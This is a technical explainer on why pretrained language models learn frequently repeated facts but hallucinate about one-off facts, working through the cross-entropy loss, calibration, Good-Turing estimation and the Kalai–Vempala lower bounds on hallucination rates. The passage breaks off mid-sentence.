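# Why pretraining can learn often-repeated facts but not one-off facts

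## How pretraining puts facts into a language model

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it outputs a probability for every word that might come next, and it can write by picking a word, appending it and repeating the step. Most of what it can state about the world comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers adjust its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well across a very large collection of text. The resulting model is called a base model. Pretraining teaches some facts far more reliably than others, in large part because the text states those facts more often.

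A good base model correctly completes "Albert Einstein was born on". It will usually also complete "The larger of 7,304,918 and 7,299,655 is" correctly, even if no page in its training text puts those two numbers side by side. But suppose the training text mentions Ines Maddern, an invented schoolteacher, only in a local obituary that includes her date of birth. Given "Ines Maddern was born on", the model will produce a date in the proper form, but almost certainly the wrong one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a finished chatbot. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

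Maddern's birthday appears in the training text, but the model gets it wrong. The model answers the number comparison correctly even though that comparison never appears in the text. So a fact's presence in the training text is neither enough nor necessary for a correct answer, and repetition alone can't explain which answers the model gets right.

### Fitting probabilities to text

Pretraining has no special machinery for facts. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, describe it, the model takes the preceding words at each position in the text and assigns a probability to the word that really comes next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: a probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs 0.69 nats, and 1/365 costs 5.90. The average loss is the cross-entropy,

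$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log q(x)],$$

where *p* is the distribution that the text *x* comes from and *q* is the model's distribution. Training nudges all the parameters, over and over, in whatever direction lowers *L*. No *q* does better than *q* = *p*, so pretraining amounts to fitting a probability distribution to text. Going word by word is no restriction here, since the log-probability of a whole document is just the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the ones before it.

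In the sentence "Ines Maddern was born on 9 November", the date can be treated as a single choice among 365. Before training on the obituary, the model has no reason to prefer any date, so it gives 9 November a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 5.90 nats. If training raises that probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 0.69, a reduction of 5.21 nats. Pretraining favours learning the date only because doing so reduces the loss. Nobody labels the sentence as true or as a fact, and the loss is calculated in the same way for where commas go.

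Learning a fact that appears once in a trillion-word corpus lowers the average loss by about five trillionths of a nat. A fact that appears 100,000 times has 100,000 times the weight in that average. Models with similar average losses can still differ in how readily they learn facts. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained the same small network at two levels of numerical precision. The final losses differed by about half a percent, but the less precise version needed 1.32 times as many repetitions of a fact to reach the same recall.

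The jump from 1/365 to 1/2 is also much larger than the effect of one reading on a real model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured that effect by rerunning a late, 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that models process.) The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to include in the training text. For documents new to the model, a single inclusion raised the log-probability by about 0.022 nats per token on average, relative to the partner left out. That is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by roughly 1.02, which would take Maddern's date from 0.274% to 0.280%. The effect grew nearly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. The 0.022 figure is an average over every word of a document,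 and the few words that carry its facts may gain more or less.

### Facts, exposures and rules

In this report, a fact has a subject, an attribute and a value. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Tom Cruise, date of birth, 3 July 1962. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in the training text, in any wording. If an obituary and a parish newsletter both give Maddern's birthday, they count as two exposures to the same fact, even if they share no sentence.

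The more important distinction is between arbitrary and systematic facts. It comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), the source for most of what follows. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be inferred from other facts or from a rule. A systematic fact, such as 17 being less than 252,395, follows from a rule that a learner can pick up. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same distinction with the publication year of *The Shining*, which is arbitrary, and 2.345754 < 8.754, which is systematic.

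The loss does not make this distinction. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of what a model can learn from predicting words include a sentence giving the square root of 4 and another naming the author of *A Room of One's Own*, and training handles both in the same way. The difference is how much the rest of the text helps the model learn each kind of fact. Every number comparison in the corpus is evidence about how comparison works, but even a million other people's birthdays are no evidence about Maddern's. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the analogy of an algorithm that learns to tell cats from dogs from enough labelled photographs, whereas no algorithm can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture.

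The line between the two classes is not always clear. Kalai and Vempala do not count lunch as arbitrary for someone who eats the same thing in the same place every day, because the habit makes it predictable. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that scientific discoveries fit neither class well, since existing data can make a hypothesis plausible without showing whether it is true.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model generates, like the wrong date for Maddern. The word applies to both base models and finished products. After pretraining, developers train the base model on instructions paired with good responses, and then on people's preferences between rival answers. This post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala's argument is about the base model, before post-training.

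### Calibration

The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy. A language model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in the source of its training text.

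If the training text gives no information about a person's birthday, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is the right forecast. But text that begins "So-and-so was born on" nearly always continues with a date rather than an admission of ignorance, so the model writes a date too, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Minimising cross-entropy tends to produce calibration because miscalibration raises the loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, imagine a model that assigns 70% probability to its favoured answer to a class of questions and is right 60% of the time. Counting only whether the favoured answer is right, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696 nats. Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673 without requiring any new knowledge.

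Kalai and colleagues make the point in general form. Let *A* be the set of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor *s*, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss becomes

$$L(q_s) = L(q) - p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,q(A)\bigr),$$

and its slope at *s* = 1 is *q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*). That is the gap between how often the model produces texts from *A* and how often such texts really occur. If the gap is not zero, a slight rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The argument needs a model flexible enough to approximate the rescaling and a training run that comes close to a local minimum. It does not need the model to be accurate; Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, calls calibration a weak form of accuracy.

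Measurements mostly support Kalai and Vempala's assumption that pretrained models are well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They drew many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning (so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer), and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but post-trained models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. These findings make the assumption credible but don't test it directly, because they come from questions with short answers, whereas Kalai and Vempala's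 proof concerns the facts in whatever a model writes unprompted.

### The long tail of a web corpus

How many facts are like Maddern's birthday depends on how often a corpus repeats each fact. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) describes a "long-tail of information that appears rarely or only once" on the web. A simple power law shows how long such a tail can be. Suppose facts are ranked from most to least frequent, and the fact at rank *r* appears 1,000,000/*r* times, rounded down. The top fact appears a million times and the second appears 500,000 times, but every fact from rank 500,001 to rank 1,000,000 appears exactly once.

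| Exposures per fact | Distinct facts | Share of distinct facts | Share of all exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 1,000 | 0.1% | 53.6% |
| 10 to 999 | 99,000 | 9.9% | 32.6% |
| 2 to 9 | 400,000 | 40% | 10.2% |
| exactly 1 | 500,000 | 50% | 3.6% |

Half of the distinct facts are singletons, meaning they have a single exposure. Under the same law, the share would still be half in a corpus a thousand times larger, because new one-off facts arrive as old ones recur. Kalai and Vempala point to this regularity when they consider whether a web-sized corpus could still contain facts that appear only once. Their bound, however, uses the kind of figure in the last column, singletons as a share of all statements of fact in the data, which is under 4% in this example. That share could be far higher for some types of fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about who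 ate what for lunch, where and why, are the only record of the event.

Real corpora have the same general shape, although nobody can directly count the facts in trillions of words, so researchers use proxies. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, count a document as relevant to the question of where Dante was born if it mentions both Dante and Florence. *KALA* (2022) counts about 60,000 named entities in NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. More than 20,000 of these entities appear only once, while CNN appears about 20,000 times. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) finds a similar curve for mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining text of a larger OLMo 2 model.

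Dong and colleagues come closest to counting facts directly. Their software extracted 1.6 billion distinct triples of subject, attribute and value from over a billion web pages, and 51% of the triples came from a single page. The extraction was noisy, and they estimate only about 30% of the triples were correct. But the single-page triples were correct nearly as often as the rest, so errors alone probably do not explain why so many triples appeared on only one page. Corpus builders also delete duplicate pages, which slightly increases the number of facts that appear only once.

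### Kalai and Vempala's claim

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model must generate falsehoods about arbitrary facts of a given type at close to the rate at which facts of that type appear exactly once in its training data. This holds whatever the model's architecture, and even if the training text contains no errors. They added that there is no statistical reason of this kind for models to make errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Different architectures and learning algorithms might therefore remove those errors, but the result doesn't show that models will avoid them.

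When a model gets a fact wrong, there are three separate questions: whether the fact was in the data, whether training stored it, and whether the model could have worked it out. Einstein's birthday was in the data many times, and training stored it. The number comparison was not in the data, but a model can work it out. Maddern's birthday was in the data and nobody could work it out, so the error came from training's failure to store it. A model with enough capacity and a different training method could in principle have kept it. Kalai and Vempala's bound concerns people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. Singletons like Maddern are used to estimate how many such people there are, because when many facts appear in the data only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

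## The error floor that one-off facts reveal

The step from facts that appear once to facts that never appear relies on a statistical method much older than language models.

### Estimating what a sample lacks

Suppose a sample contains ten statements of people's birthdays, each drawn independently from the same source. One person's birthday appears four times, another's appears three times, and three people's appear once each. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the source gives a birthday the sample lacks. The sample supports a good estimate of this probability. If we remove one of the ten statements at random, the other nine will lack that person's birthday only if it appeared once in the sample, which happens 30% of the time. An eleventh statement should give a new birthday about as often.

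This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It equals the singleton rate, the number of singletons divided by the number of statements. Three of the five people in the sample (60%) are singletons, but the estimate is 30% because the sample has ten statements. Likewise, if the statements in the earlier power-law corpus were independent draws, only about 3.6% of further statements would contain a new fact.

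The algebra is short. If fact *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the sample has *n* statements, the averages over all possible samples are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{singleton rate}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}.$$

Corresponding terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the sums never differ by more than 1/*n*, however many facts there are and however unevenly the source repeats them. A single sample can stray from its average, and ten statements are far too few to rely on. But with a million statements, the estimate lies within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass, with 99% confidence, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues take from McAllester and Ortiz.

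### The 2024 bound

In Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model writes documents without any prompt, and each document makes at most one claim of the type under study. The hallucination rate is the probability that the model writes a false claim. Their simplest bound holds for any learning algorithm, with probability at least 99% over the training data:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

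Here *n* is the number of training documents, |*F*| is the number of true claims and |*H*| is the number of plausible false ones. With a million training documents, a singleton rate of 0.20, miscalibration of 0.05 and a million plausible false claims for every true one, the bound is 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.1427. At least 14% of the documents this model writes will therefore contain a falsehood.

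The constants come from the choice of 99% confidence. For a failure probability of δ, the 300 becomes 3/δ and the last term becomes the square root of 6 ln(6/δ)/*n*. At δ = 0.01 that root is about 6.2/√*n*, which Kalai and Vempala round up. At 90% confidence, the 300 would be 30.

To define miscalibration for a model that writes claims rather than forecasts, we group all possible claims by the probability the model gives them. We then divide each group's real probability equally among its claims. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between this averaged distribution and the model's own, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of claims. It is zero for a model that matches the source exactly, and also for a useless model that gives every claim the same probability.

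Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to claims rather than words, so that all wordings of a claim count together. They illustrate why this is needed with trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. Trigram models are calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish, so their calibration has no bearing on facts. However, miscalibration over claims is infeasible to compute for many models. The 0.05 in the example is an assumption, not a typical measurement.

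### What the bound assumes

The lower bound assumes that the training documents are independent draws from a source that does not change. Real corpora violate this, since the world changes and web pages copy one another. Kalai and Vempala reply that they want a lower bound for an ideal world, where one might have hoped for no errors. That reply works less well for independence than for the other idealisations, because independence makes the singleton rate a good estimate of the missing mass. Deleting duplicate pages makes a fact that fifty sites copied word for word look like a singleton, so the singleton rate overstates how much is missing. Including every document twice lowers the singleton rate to zero, although the corpus still lacks the same facts.

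The training text must also be true, and every true claim must have some chance of appearing in it. This makes truth relative to the source. Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation* that, in this framework, a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is nowhere in Wikipedia. The limit of one claim per document is a simplification that may affect the result. Kalai and Vempala concede that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts, in which case the bound would not apply.

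The 2024 bound is useful only when false claims far outnumber true ones. This holds for claims about who ate what, when, where and why, which can be wrong in many ways. But a claim about a known person's birthday can be wrong in only 364 ways, so the bound subtracts 300/364, or about 0.82, from the singleton rate. That cancels any singleton rate below 82%, which makes the bound nearly useless for birthdays, the standard example of an arbitrary fact. The 2025 version fixes this problem.

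The most important assumption is regularity, which means that, given the training data, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in the source. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple world that satisfies it, in which the true claims are picked at random from all the plausible ones, put in a random order, and assigned frequencies by a power law. The claims in the data then give no evidence about which unseen claims are true.

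Real facts usually contain hints about other facts. If the data record that someone ate a tuna sandwich at one café on Tuesday, they did not eat that lunch at another café. Kalai and Vempala therefore allow an unseen claim to be up to *r* times as likely as the average unseen claim, which multiplies the falsehood term by *r*. In a world where each person eats one random food at one random place each day, *r* is roughly the total number of lunches divided by the number missing from the data. It is about 2 if half the lunches are missing, and large only if very few are. A rule that predicts unseen facts violates the assumption of no hints more seriously, and a later section covers that case.

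Uzunoglu and colleagues relax regularity in another way. They allow for scientific discoveries by adding a set of candidate claims, such as formulas for materials that nobody has yet made, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Among the candidates a model writes, the expected ratio of true claims to false ones then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model is expected to make one discovery per falsehood. Under the original assumptions it would make almost none. When the researchers trained models on materials science and gene regulation data with controlled singleton rates, higher rates consistently led to more discoveries. The missing mass therefore measures how much a calibrated model will write beyond its data. The conclusion that nearly all of this writing is false depends on regularity and the scarcity of true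 claims.

### Why the bound holds

Let *p* be the source, *q* the model and *U* the set of claims absent from the training data. Since the training data are all true, every false claim is in *U*. The hallucination rate is therefore the weight that the model puts on *U*, less whatever part of it happens to fall on true claims:

$$q(H) = q(U) - q(U \cap F).$$

The proof has to show that *q*(*U*) is large and *q*(*U* ∩ *F*) is tiny.

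A perfectly calibrated model is the source averaged within groups, and this averaging moves little weight from unseen claims to seen ones. If a group has 10 claims that are in the training data and 990 that are not, the unseen claims have 99% of the group's weight after averaging, so they keep at least 99% of what they had before. In a group with ten seen claims and one unseen claim, the unseen one might lose most of its weight, but under regularity no single unseen claim is expected to have much. Since unseen claims vastly outnumber seen ones, the expected loss over all groups is negligible. If the model is miscalibrated by 0.05, its weight on *U* can be lower by at most another 0.05. Hence *q*(*U*) is at least about the missing mass minus the miscalibration.

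The second step reverses the order of events. In reality the facts are settled before anyone collects the training data. For the analysis, Kalai and Vempala fix the training data first, which also fixes the model, and then draw the facts from all the possibilities consistent with the data. The probabilities are the same either way, but this order makes it clear that the model cannot depend on which unseen claims are true. Each unseen claim has the same small chance of being true, at most |*F*|/|*H*|, so however the model distributes its weight over *U*, the expected share on true claims is no larger. With a million falsehoods per fact, at most about one in a million of the model's unseen claims can be expected to be true.

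Both steps concern averages. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 times its mean. Applying this turns the results about averages into a guarantee with 99% confidence, and is the source of the large factor of 300. Finally, the Good-Turing estimate replaces the unobservable missing mass with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by training small models on invented records of people, with details such as birth date, birthplace, degree and employer. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate. Random records satisfy the regularity assumption almost by construction, so the experiment confirms that the theorem describes real training runs when its assumptions hold. It doesn't test how closely web text meets those assumptions.

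### Singletons as stand-ins

The theorem counts only errors about claims absent from the training data, so the bound doesn't imply that models get singletons wrong. In one gloss on the bound, Kalai and colleagues expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of birthday facts occur just once in the training data. This is easy to misread, because the two figures refer to different people. A model may memorise every singleton, including Ines Maddern's birthday, and still err at least as often as the bound requires. Kalai and Vempala construct a simple memorising algorithm that does this, to show that the bound can't be much improved.

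Suppose a calibrated model has perfectly learned all five birthdays in the sample of ten statements. About 70% of its statements give those birthdays, all correctly. The other 30% give birthdays for people who were not in the sample, and nearly all of these are wrong. The model could avoid these errors by repeating only the five birthdays it knows, but it would then give zero probability to statements that make up about 30% of the source, and its cross-entropy loss would be infinite. If the model had also forgotten some of the five birthdays, it would make more errors than the theorem requires.

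### From judging claims to writing them

Kalai and colleagues reached the floor again by another route in 2025, this time with prompts and with "I don't know" as a possible response. They start from the idea that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. In a task they call Is-It-Valid, a classifier sees a piece of text and must decide whether it is valid or an error. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, which is all valid, and half are random picks from the set *E* of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier: accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and reject it otherwise. If err is the rate at which the model writes errors and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the rate at which this classifier makes mistakes, then

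$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where |*V*| is the number of valid texts. The symbol δ now stands for a calibration gap: the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the source. This is the gap that appeared earlier as the slope of the training loss, and it is much easier to measure than miscalibration over all claims. An auditor need only compare the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of the model's own texts above it.

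The proof treats false acceptances and false rejections separately. Each error that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The classifier accepts it because the model writes it with probability above 1/|*E*|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. Among the texts that the classifier rejects, the source gives probability only to valid ones, and half of that probability counts as classification error. The model gives the rejected texts nearly the same total probability, within δ. At most |*V*| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so very little of the total can go to valid texts and the rest must go to errors.

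If a classifier can do no better than a coin flip, the inequality implies that the model makes errors almost all the time, whatever the reason for the difficulty. A trigram model, for example, can't reliably complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". It predicts from only the last two words, which are identical in both prompts, so it errs at least half the time across the two. A better model would remove that failure, but arbitrary facts are difficult because the data contain no pattern to find.

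For that case Kalai and colleagues define an Arbitrary Facts model. Each prompt, such as a request for a particular person's birthday, has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random and independently of all the others. The training text responds to a prompt either with the correct answer or with "I don't know", in proportions that can vary from prompt to prompt. A singleton is now a prompt that the training text answers exactly once, not counting any "I don't know". With *N* training examples, a singleton rate of sr and at least *m* wrong answers to every prompt, any learning algorithm satisfies, with probability at least 99%,

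$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The proof reorders events in the same way. The model can't depend on answers that are absent from its data, so we can imagine choosing those answers after training ends. The classifier's expected error on an unseen prompt is then exactly one half, whatever it accepts or rejects. Doubling this error and summing over the unseen prompts gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The 2 in 2/*m* counts the valid responses to a prompt, which are the right answer and "I don't know".

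For birthdays, 2/*m* is 2/364, or 0.0055, compared with 0.82 in the earlier bound, but the newer theorem has a larger sample-size term. The table shows both bounds for a singleton rate of 0.20 and a calibration term of 0.05, although the two theorems measure calibration differently.

| Type of fact | Training examples | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthdays (364 wrong answers) | 1 million | below zero | 2.7% |
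| Birthdays (364 wrong answers) | 1 billion | below zero | 13.9% |
| A million falsehoods per fact | 1 million | 14.3% | 3.2% |
| A million falsehoods per fact | 1 billion | 14.9% | 14.5% |

The theorem allows "I don't know" as a response, so it also shows that a calibrated base model abstains about as often as the writers of its training text did. If people wrote "I don't know" whenever a stranger's birthday came up, a calibrated model would too, and the error floor for birthdays would be low. But people rarely write this in real text.

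The theorem also assumes that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the prompts in the training text. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and suggest that error rates may be higher when it fails. Error rates could also be lower. For example, people who ask about Einstein more often than the training text mentions him will see fewer errors than the floor implies, because the floor is an average over all prompts.

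### Weight on unseen claims

Das and Srivastava show that bad calibration does not by itself prevent a model from hallucinating, a possibility the 2024 theorem left open because it assumes calibration. Their central quantity is the innovation rate, *q*(*U*), which is the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. It depends only on the model and the data, so a developer can estimate it by generating statements and searching for them in the training data.

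A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contain no falsehoods. The converse is nearly true. Let *K* be the largest possible number of true statements. Under regularity, any unseen statement is true with probability at most *K*/|*U*|, so if the model gives even one of them a positive probability, it hallucinates with probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|. This bound does not assume calibration, which matters only because a calibrated model with any missing mass must innovate.

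The rates match closely too. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is again a failure probability,

$$q(H) \;\ge\; q(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right).$$

If there are a million unseen statements for every true one, then with 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of the weight on unseen statements falls on false ones. A separate result gives a much smaller lower bound on the error rate, *q*(*U*)/(*K* + 1), but with the higher confidence of 1 − *K*/|*U*|. The proof works because true statements are rare, so they receive little of the weight if the model spreads it thinly, and if the model concentrates it on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

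Das and Srivastava also weaken the assumptions. The 2024 paper assumes regularity, meaning that unseen claims are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala can drop the assumption of equal frequencies, but the falsehood term then grows with the size of the corpus and the bound eventually becomes vacuous, which left open whether a large enough corpus might eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava assume only that unseen claims are equally likely to be true, and their bounds do not weaken as the corpus grows. More data can still reduce hallucination, but only by reducing the weight that the model puts on unseen claims.

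The improvement is less useful for predicting error rates from the corpus alone. To get back from innovation to missing mass without assuming equal frequencies, Das and Srivastava must allow for the worst-case averaging, in which one unseen claim shares a group with all *K* seen ones and keeps only 1/(*K* + 1) of its weight. This shrinks the missing mass in their bound by the same factor. With a missing mass of 0.20 and only a thousand true facts, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate for a perfectly calibrated model is at most 0.02%. The 2024 and 2025 bounds therefore remain the relevant ones for estimating how often a model errs, although they require stronger assumptions.

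Das and Srivastava's experiments are small. On invented records like Miao and Kearns's, simple word-sequence models had identical innovation and hallucination rates, which Das and Srivastava say one might have expected. They also trained such models on 2,350 short customer reviews and asked a human and four language models to judge the output. The share of output judged to be hallucinations closely followed the share absent from the training data. But the judges decided whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the result is as much about fluency as about facts.

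### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to the view that all language models must hallucinate is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which responds "I don't know" to everything else and so never hallucinates. Many writers have argued that hallucination is a permanent feature of language models, and the theorem that calibrated models "must hallucinate" seems to support them, but Kalai and Vempala rejected this reading of their result in 2024.

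The counterexample is consistent with the theorem because the system is badly calibrated to ordinary text. The 2024 inequality can be rearranged to show that the hallucination rate plus the miscalibration must be at least the singleton rate, apart from the small terms. With a singleton rate of 0.20, a model can hallucinate 15% of the time with miscalibration of 0.05, or not at all with miscalibration of 0.20. Miao and Kearns deliberately raised miscalibration by giving extra weight in training to 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, and in some cases this halved the hallucination rate.

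Pretraining discourages this escape because miscalibration raises the loss, so the escape usually has to come after pretraining. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues reply to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." Suppose 20 of 100 birthday questions concern people who never appear in the training data. A post-trained model that answers the other 80 correctly and declines these 20 makes no errors. The missing mass limits how much such a model can know without forcing it to produce falsehoods.

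To abstain, a model must distinguish what it knows from what it is guessing. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which a model's internal activity, probabilities or answers to follow-up questions helped reveal when it was hallucinating. So the model often has some of the information it needs, and post-training can teach it to use that information.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for that answer. Guessing a stranger's birthday on such a test has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, and the same guess has an expected score of about −9.

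## Why the floor disappears for facts that recur

The floor comes from facts missing from the training text. If a source states every fact of some type many times, very few of them will be missing from a sample of its text, so the floor for that type will be close to zero.

### How fast the floor falls

Suppose a type consists of *N* equally common facts, and the corpus makes *n* independent statements about them. Each fact then has *k* = *n*/*N* expected exposures. The probability that all *n* statements miss a given fact is

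$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-k}.$$

Because the facts are equally common, the missing mass is about *e*<sup>−*k*</sup>. A fact is about *k* times more likely to appear exactly once than not to appear at all. But there are also *k* statements for every fact, so dividing the number of singletons by the number of statements cancels the *k*, and the singleton rate is about *e*<sup>−*k*</sup> too.

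| Expected exposures per fact | Facts that never appear | Facts that appear exactly once | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

The floor falls smoothly, with no sudden drop between one appearance and two. It depends on the expected number of exposures for a type of fact, not on how often any single fact appears. When facts have one expected exposure each, 26% of them will appear at least twice by chance, but the floor for the type is still 37%. When they have ten, about one fact in 2,200 will appear only once, but the floor is negligible.

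The guaranteed minimum error rate reaches zero at fewer expected exposures than the table suggests, because the 2024 bound subtracts other terms from the singleton rate. With a million documents, the sample-size term alone is 0.7 percentage points, which is enough to reduce the minimum to zero at five expected exposures. A miscalibration of 0.05 is enough to do so at three expected exposures.

The average number of exposures can be misleading when some facts are much more common than others. Suppose 90% of statements concern facts with 100 expected exposures, and the other 10% concern facts with one. The average fact has about nine expected exposures, which would imply a missing mass of 0.01% if all the facts were equally common. The actual missing mass is 3.7%, nearly all of it from the rare facts.

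More text lowers the floor quickly only if the set of facts is fixed. For a fixed set such as the capitals of countries, ten times as much text gives ten times as many exposures per fact, which would lower the floor from 37% to 0.005%. But people eat new lunches every day, so a larger corpus of lunch posts mostly contains more lunches, and the number of exposures to each one barely changes.

### A separate floor for each type of fact

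Kalai and Vempala extend their bound to several types of fact at once. If there are *T* types, then with 99% confidence every type *i* satisfies

$$\text{hallucination rate}_i \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate}_i - \text{miscalibration}_i - 300\,T\rho - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(600\,T)}{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of training documents and ρ is the largest ratio of true claims to plausible false ones in any type. The factors of *T* arise because the proof divides the 1% chance of failure among the types. They cost little if false claims vastly outnumber true ones: going from one type to ten raises the last term only from about 6.2/√*n* to 7.2/√*n*.

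Suppose a corpus of a million documents includes 100,000 lunch posts, half of them singletons, and 100,000 references to publications, of which 100 are singletons. As shares of all documents, the singleton rates are 5% for lunches and 0.01% for references. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model must write a false lunch post in at least 4.3% of its documents. If a tenth of its documents are lunch posts, at least 43% of those posts are false. For references the bound is below zero, so it doesn't require the model to make any errors.

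Kalai and Vempala draw this contrast between lunches and references, but the numbers here are invented. They reason that people publish in order to be read, so a reference should appear many times. Even an uncited paper tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several competing indexes. They allow an exception for very recent publications, perhaps those published within the last day. They did not count how often references appear in any corpus, so the low singleton rate for references is a plausible guess.

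Whoever applies the bound can choose the types, provided the assumptions hold within each one. For example, facts about famous people and facts about everyone else could be separate types, and nearly all of the floor would come from the second.

### A learner that reaches the floor

When the floor is zero, the lower bound guarantees only that the error rate is at least zero, which is true of every model. Showing that errors on recurring facts are avoidable requires an upper bound, which Kalai and Vempala provide with a memorising algorithm that is calibrated and makes few errors.

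The algorithm records every fact in the training data and calculates the singleton rate. It then divides probability equal to the singleton rate evenly among all plausible claims that are not in the data, and divides the rest evenly among the recorded facts. In the earlier sample of ten statements about five people's birthdays, the singleton rate was 30%, so each of the five known birthdays would get a probability of 14%, and all other plausible birthday claims would share the remaining 30%.

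All of the algorithm's falsehoods are among the unseen claims, so its hallucination rate can't exceed the singleton rate. Because it uses only two levels of probability, one for seen claims and one for unseen claims, its miscalibration is the gap between the singleton rate and the true missing mass. That gap is small for a large corpus, so the algorithm is also close to calibrated. For a type of fact with ten expected exposures, the algorithm would hallucinate about 0.005% of the time.

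Kalai and Vempala call the algorithm "neither efficient nor a good LM". Running it would require listing every plausible claim, true or false, and there are far too many. Its predictions are also poor. In the sample of ten, one person's birthday appeared four times and three other people's appeared once each, yet the algorithm gives each birthday a probability of 14%. It also always uses the same document to express a given claim.

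The 2025 theorem by Kalai and colleagues improves on this with an efficient algorithm that is perfectly calibrated in their sense. With 99% confidence, its error rate on birthdays is at most

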